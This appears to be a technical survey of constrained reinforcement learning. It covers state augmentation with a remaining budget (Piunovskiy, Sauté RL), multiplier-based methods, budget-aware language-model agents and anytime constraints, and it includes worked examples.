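*Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) considers an agent that minimizes one expected discounted loss while keeping a second discounted loss within a limit d with probability one. Piunovskiy adds the second loss accumulated so far to the state and makes the first loss infinite once that total exceeds d. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding d then has an infinite expected loss, so the problem no longer needs a separate constraint.

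If the model does not change with time, the agent can track its remaining budget b instead, which starts at d and follows the rule for a carried-over budget. In terms of rewards and costs, Bellman's equation becomes

V(s, b) = max over a of { r(s, a) + β · E[V(s′, (b − c(s, a))/γ)] } if b ≥ 0,

V(s, b) = −∞ if b < 0,

where β is the discount factor for reward and γ the one for cost. The two may differ, because γ only affects how the budget changes. Even then, the agent does not need to randomize or keep track of the time.

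An agent that solves this problem again from its current state and remaining budget finds that its old plan is still optimal. If it uses the original budget d instead, it can overspend, like any other agent that replans with a fresh budget.

Piunovskiy warns that problems of this kind often have no permitted policy. They are more promising when the agent is allocating a resource, because the agent, not chance, then determines how much it uses at each step.

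### A server with a limited supply of fast service

Piunovskiy's example is a server that handles one customer at a time. While it is busy, it turns away any customer who arrives, and the operator incurs a penalty. The operator can run the server at normal or high speed. High speed makes the current job more likely to finish in the next step but uses e units of a resource. The operator wants to minimize expected discounted penalties while keeping total resource use within d on every run.

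If resource use is not discounted, the best rule is to run at high speed whenever the server is busy and at least e units are left. Piunovskiy proves this by pairing possible runs of the system over a fixed number of steps. An operator who delays a fast step either does no better or never gets to use it. The result carries over to discounted penalties because a discounted sum is equivalent to an undiscounted sum over a random number of steps.

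Suppose, for illustration, that a customer arrives with probability 0.5 at each step, a job finishes with probability 0.2 at normal speed and 0.8 at high speed, and each lost customer incurs a penalty of 10. Penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The server is busy, and the operator has one unit of budget left, enough for one fast step. The expected discounted penalties are 34.0 if the operator uses it now, 34.5 if the operator waits at least one step before using it, and 37.7 if the operator never uses it.

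Discounting the resource can reverse this, because an unspent budget grows. With a cost discount of 0.5, the one unit becomes two at the next step. Spending one unit per step then never exhausts the budget, since (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2. An operator who waits one step can therefore run at high speed whenever the server is busy from then on, and expected penalties fall to 23.8. Piunovskiy proves that if the discount factor for penalties is at most 0.5, using the resource immediately remains optimal whatever the resource's discount factor. When the penalty discount factor is 0.5, penalties in this example are 7.1 if the operator acts immediately and 7.8 after waiting.

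He also solves the queue under a limit on the average, with the same discount factor for penalties and resource use. Many policies are then optimal. In the example with a shared factor of 0.9, each discounted unit of resource lowers expected penalties by 3.7 no matter when the operator uses it, as long as the limit still restricts the operator. A fresh-budget re-planner's behavior would therefore depend on how its solver breaks ties, as in the one-state example.

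Keeping the remaining budget in the state is not enough to make an average limit time-consistent. Piunovskiy describes two larger states that are sufficient. With the first, which he credits to a 2004 paper by Chen and Blankenship, the agent chooses a new threshold for each possible next state, as in Chow and Pavone's dynamic program. The second uses the probability distribution over states, as Carpentier and colleagues later did.

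### Sauté RL: learning with a budget in view

Piunovskiy's agent knows the model. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022; short for "safety augmented") applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its remaining budget z along with the ordinary state. The budget starts at d and changes from z to (z − c)/γ after each step. While z is at least zero, the agent receives its ordinary task cost to minimize. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty n at every step instead.

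With an infinite penalty for overspending, the problem would be the same as Piunovskiy's, but learning algorithms cannot use infinite numbers. Sootla and colleagues prove that Bellman's equation holds for every finite penalty n, and that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. With a finite penalty, an agent may still accept a small chance of overspending if it gains enough by doing so.

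The penalty has another consequence, which the paper does not discuss. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has overspent can never bring z back to zero. Every action then leads to the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to limit further costs.

The method changes the simulated environment but not the learning algorithm, so Sootla and colleagues could combine it with several existing algorithms. They also divide z by d so that the ratio starts at 1. They write that this ratio always stays between zero and one, but that is true only if costs are undiscounted and the agent does not overspend. In all their experiments, the cost discount for Sauté RL is 1, so the remaining budget cannot grow.

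The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, balance a double pendulum, move a robot arm (Reacher), and drive a robot to a goal next to an unsafe zone. Sootla and colleagues mainly compared versions of TRPO, a standard learning algorithm. One version had no constraint. The Lagrangian version adjusted a multiplier during training, and a third version did so with a more elaborate controller, called PID. A fourth limited CVaR instead of average cost. They also tested CPO (constrained policy optimization), which builds the limit on average cost into each policy update.

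The table gives safety costs per episode, recorded during training.

| Method | Reacher, mean (budget 10) | Reacher, 99th percentile | Point robot, mean (budget 20) | Point robot, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.2 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 55.1 |
| CPO | 10.0 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 58.0 |
| Lagrangian | 6.4 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 55.1 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 59.8 |
| CVaR limit | 7.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 33.0 |
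| Sauté | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Sauté RL was the only method whose 99th percentile cost stayed within the budget in both tasks. It also had the lowest task performance in both, but by small margins. On Reacher it scored −61.35, compared with −60.85 for the unconstrained agent. With the point robot it scored 2.77, while the other methods scored between 2.89 and 2.96.

The point robot experiment is a weak test of the other algorithms. The unconstrained agent's average cost was already below 20, and Sootla and colleagues set the budget near that average, so an average limit required little change from CPO and the Lagrangian methods. Their high cost percentiles show how much an average limit permits and are not evidence that the algorithms failed to meet it.

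The results do not show that Sauté RL is safe with probability one. In the pendulum task, no test run exceeded the budget, but with 500 runs per algorithm, a true violation rate of 0.1% could easily produce that result. With the driving robots, a few test runs did exceed the budget.

To test the effect of showing the agent its remaining budget, Sootla and colleagues removed z from the agent's observations but kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent then left much of its budget unused and did the task considerably worse. On the single pendulum, the change made little difference. They explain that all single-pendulum runs began near the same position, so the agent had about the same budget left at any given time. Observing z matters when an agent can reach the same state with different amounts of budget left.

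Sootla and colleagues list violations during training as an unsolved problem. A later paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), studies this problem. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also adds the accumulated cost to the state, but adapts the penalties to limits on expected cost, the probability of overspending, and CVaR.

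### Tracking a budget under an average limit

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a tracked budget to enforce the original limit on expected cost. Their agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, such as ship movements in the Singapore Strait, because trial and error with real ships would be too dangerous. It estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action, removes every action whose estimate exceeds the current budget, and chooses among the rest to maximize reward.

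Subtracting the exact costs from the budget works in a deterministic problem but not in a stochastic one. In the discounted version of Haviv's example, the budget computed this way permits the overspending in y and leaves no permitted action in z.

For stochastic problems, Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity. The following rule, given here as an illustration, has the properties such a quantity needs. Let m(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s, and m(s, a) the lowest expected cost if the agent first takes action a. The next budget is

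b′ = m(s′) + (b − m(s, a))/γ.

Each next state's budget is its lowest possible expected cost plus the same share of the surplus. In the example, the lowest possible expected cost from x is 0.9, which leaves a surplus of 0.1. The budget is therefore 0.11 at y and 2.11 at z, and the discounted average of the two is exactly 1. The agent always has a permitted action, and its expected cost from the start stays within the limit. If the agent keeps this budget, re-planning does not change its behavior. However, the extra 0.11 at z goes unused, while the budget at y is too small to permit b. The agent therefore takes a and earns 4.5, compared with 5.5 for the committed plan.

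Brahmanage and Kumar report that their method matches or outperforms existing methods on standard benchmarks and the shipping task while staying within the limits.

### Keeping a price that responds to the past

An agent can also carry a multiplier and adjust it as it acts. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) motivates this with a monitoring task in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It cannot stay at the base for two steps in a row, and must pass through it to get from one region to the other.

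No fixed rewards for time in the regions reliably produce this behavior. Suppose each step at the base earns a reward of 1. If one region earns more per step than the other, the agent never returns to the less valuable one. If both earn the same amount but less than 1, the agent leaves each region immediately, so the two regions together get only half of its time instead of the required two thirds. If both earn the same amount but more than 1, it stays in one region forever. If both earn 1, every policy is equally good, so optimizing the reward does not single out the required one. The discounted version of Haviv's example has the same problem at a multiplier of 10.

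Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy whose state includes the Lagrange multipliers. During execution, the agent raises a region's multiplier after spending too little time there and lowers it, but never below zero, after spending more than required. With a step size of 0.3 and long intervals between updates, for example, the agent would visit the regions in turn for almost forty intervals, until the multipliers passed 1. After that, it would sometimes stay in one region for a whole interval, and the share of time spent in each region would settle at about a third.

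They prove that in each run, with probability one, the long-run averages meet the requirements, and that the expected reward is within a small margin of the optimum. The agent may still fall short for any finite length of time, as it does during the first forty intervals here, and the result does not cover discounted costs. It also assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin, which rules out Haviv's original example, where the lowest possible share of bad states is exactly 0.125.

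The updates never converge to a policy that the agent could follow without them. Resetting the multipliers once does not affect the long-run averages. If an operator resets them to zero at every update, the agent always acts as if time in the regions had no value, and it may never visit one of the regions. Each multiplier acts as a budget because, until it reaches zero, it is proportional to the shortfall the agent has accumulated.

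Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, make this connection explicit. They add the accumulated violation z to the state, as Sauté RL does in reverse, but replace its penalty with a gradual one. The agent's reward at each step becomes

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where Φ is zero when the agent is within its limit, then rises slowly at first and later in a straight line. The slope of Φ acts as a price on further violations. It is zero while the agent has room to spare and rises to a fixed maximum as violations accumulate. Over a whole run, the Φ terms cancel except for the last one, so the agent maximizes its total reward minus a penalty on its final violation.

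For an agent that has to learn the model as it acts, Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the total violation and the reward lost in T steps grow roughly in proportion to √T. The bound on the average violation per step is therefore about a tenth as large for a run 100 times as long. The guarantee covers the costs of a single run rather than an average over runs, but it allows temporary overspending. An agent that keeps z can replan without changing its behavior, whereas resetting z to zero would erase the record of its past violations.

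### Policies that take the budget as an input

Once the budget is part of the state, the same policy can work for many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained agents on the double pendulum with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. They did about as well as agents trained for 40 and 80, apart from a few runs that exceeded the budget. When each training episode instead used a random budget between 5 and 100, the agents stayed within the limit more reliably.

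A budgeted MDP is a model whose policy takes the remaining budget as an input. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that carry out tasks over many turns. The budget limits the number of tokens (pieces of text the model generates), calls to other software, or steps in the environment. At every turn, the prompt includes the total and remaining budget, both undiscounted.

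Lamb and colleagues warn against a single limit that averages over all the budgets used in training, because an agent could meet it by exceeding small budgets and staying under large ones. Suppose half the tasks allow 10 calls and half allow 30. An agent that always uses 18 calls is below the average budget of 20 but exceeds the budget on every 10-call task. Two of their training methods therefore learn a separate penalty for exceeding each budget.

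The experiments compared eleven training objectives on two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The tasks came from AppWorld, where agents solve tasks by writing code, and from a simple grid world. Training with penalties for overspending greatly increased the share of tasks solved within budget, compared with untrained models and with models rewarded only for success. The improvement extended to budgets that did not occur in training. A penalty that rises smoothly once the budget is exceeded most often gave the highest success rate at a given budget, while a fixed negative reward for any overspending generally gave the best compliance with the budget.

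Most of these objectives let the agent overspend but penalize it according to how often or how far it does so, instead of imposing an average limit or a strict limit on every run. One simple objective gives zero reward to any run that exceeds the budget. As in Sauté RL, an agent that has already overspent then loses nothing by overspending further. A penalty that grows with the excess still gives it a reason to stop.

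A language-model agent in effect replans at every turn, because it chooses each action from the text so far. That text includes the remaining budget, so the agent plans with what is left. If the surrounding software stated only the original budget and removed earlier turns from the prompt, the same agent would replan each time as if it had the full budget.

The prompt also differs between an agent with 10 calls left out of 100 and one that has just started with 10. If all that matters is success within the budget, the two should act alike in the same situation. But Lamb and colleagues measure overspending as a fraction of the original budget, so five extra calls count as 5% for the first agent and 50% for the second. If a penalty depends on that fraction, the agents have a reason to act differently.

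### When training does the re-planning

Most constrained reinforcement learning does not re-plan after training. Methods such as CPO train one policy until its average cost per episode is within the limit, and the agent then follows that policy. Its choices depend on the ordinary state and not on the remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues question whether such a policy can be optimal under an average limit. Feinberg and Shwartz proved that it can be in a finite problem with a single discount factor, but the policy is optimal only for the starting distribution it was computed for.

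The double pendulum experiment shows that dependence, even though the environment is deterministic. CPO and the Lagrangian method learned policies that prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost was within the limit, but the cost of individual runs varied widely. The random starting position has the same role as the branches in Haviv's example.

The effect can be large when the starting distribution changes. Suppose episodes of the discounted Haviv example begin in state z or y, and the average cost must not exceed 1.11. If 10% of training episodes begin in z, the best policy takes b in y, at an average cost of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. If half of episodes begin in z after deployment, the same policy costs 1.5 on average, which is over the limit, although the agent's circumstances in y have not changed.

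Training can also renew the budget, although this is an inference from the definitions and none of the studies discussed here tests it. An engineer might start new training episodes from states saved in the middle of earlier runs, perhaps to give the agent more practice with difficult situations. If each episode has the full limit, the agent learns to solve the problem from those later states with a fresh budget. In the discounted Haviv example, an agent that trains further from y with a limit of 1 learns to take b every time. If it then starts from x again, its expected cost is 1.35, the same as the naive re-planner's.

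Cutting long runs into shorter episodes can have a similar effect. A limit of 10 over 100 steps allows an average cost of 0.1 per step. If the engineer divides each run into four episodes of 25 steps and keeps the limit at 10, the agent may incur 0.4 per step, or 40 over the whole run, while each training episode appears to comply.

For a sample-path constraint, the engineer can prevent this by saving the remaining budget with each state. For an average limit, the engineer needs each saved state together with the budget the original plan allocated to it. Keeping the multiplier fixed during the additional training would help in some problems, but in Haviv's discounted example it would leave a and b tied.

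### The price of keeping track

A remaining budget is a single number, but it can take very many values. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study cost limits that must hold at every step of every run, even if later refunds would bring the total back down. For example, a car that runs out of fuel cannot reach a filling station farther along the road. If costs are never negative, such a limit is the same as a sample-path constraint on the total cost.

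An agent may do arbitrarily badly if it does not remember its costs. Suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the second step, the agent can earn 100 at a cost of 1. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward half the time, for an expected reward of 50. An agent that does not remember must always refuse the reward.

To find the best policy, McMahan and Zhu list every combination of state and accumulated cost that the agent could reach without risking a violation. The list can be very long. An agent that decides whether to make each of 15 purchases can reach only 16 different totals if every purchase costs 1, but 32,768 if the prices start at 1 and double each time. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem is a special case. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that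 satisfies all of them is NP-hard.

Rounding costs down makes the calculation manageable. The exact method took about a minute on a problem with 15 steps, while a rounded version that let the agent exceed its budget by up to 10% took about two seconds on problems with 100 steps. An engineer who cannot accept any excess can plan with a smaller budget, but the reward may then fall sharply. If the only worthwhile action costs exactly 1, reducing the budget to 0.99 rules it out, though an agent under an average limit of 0.99 could still take it 99% of the time. But in tests on random problems, the stricter budget gave rewards close to those of the approximate method. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial-Time* extends polynomial-time approximation to average limits with deterministic policies, as well as to limits on every run.

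Learning systems such as Sauté RL avoid listing every combination of state and budget by giving the budget to a neural network as an input. They still need data from many of these combinations, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Lagrangian methods may learn from fewer examples.

A limit that must hold on every run is also conservative, because it permits an action only if the action's highest possible cost fits within the remaining budget. Suppose an action costs nothing with probability 0.99 and 5 with probability 0.01. An agent with 4 left in its budget cannot take this action, however large the reward, even though the expected cost is 0.05.

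Limits on each step can be stricter still. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can satisfy an average budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. Its method converts the remaining budget and the number of steps left into a maximum cost for the next action. If this maximum were an equal share of the remaining budget, an agent with a budget of 10 and five steps left could not take an action that costs 5, even if all the other steps cost nothing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every state the agent visits to be safe. This rule needs no budget, and the same states remain acceptable whenever the agent re-plans, but it cannot limit the total cost.

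An agent with a correct model and a permitted plan never runs out of permitted actions, because Piunovskiy's equation rules out any action that could lead to a state without them. An agent with a learned or mistaken model may still reach such a state after bad luck. All its options then have a value of −∞, so the equation gives it no basis for choosing among them, although some may be far more harmful than others. The designer has to supply a separate rule for this case, such as switching to the policy with the lowest expected cost. ARCS computes that policy in advance as a fallback.
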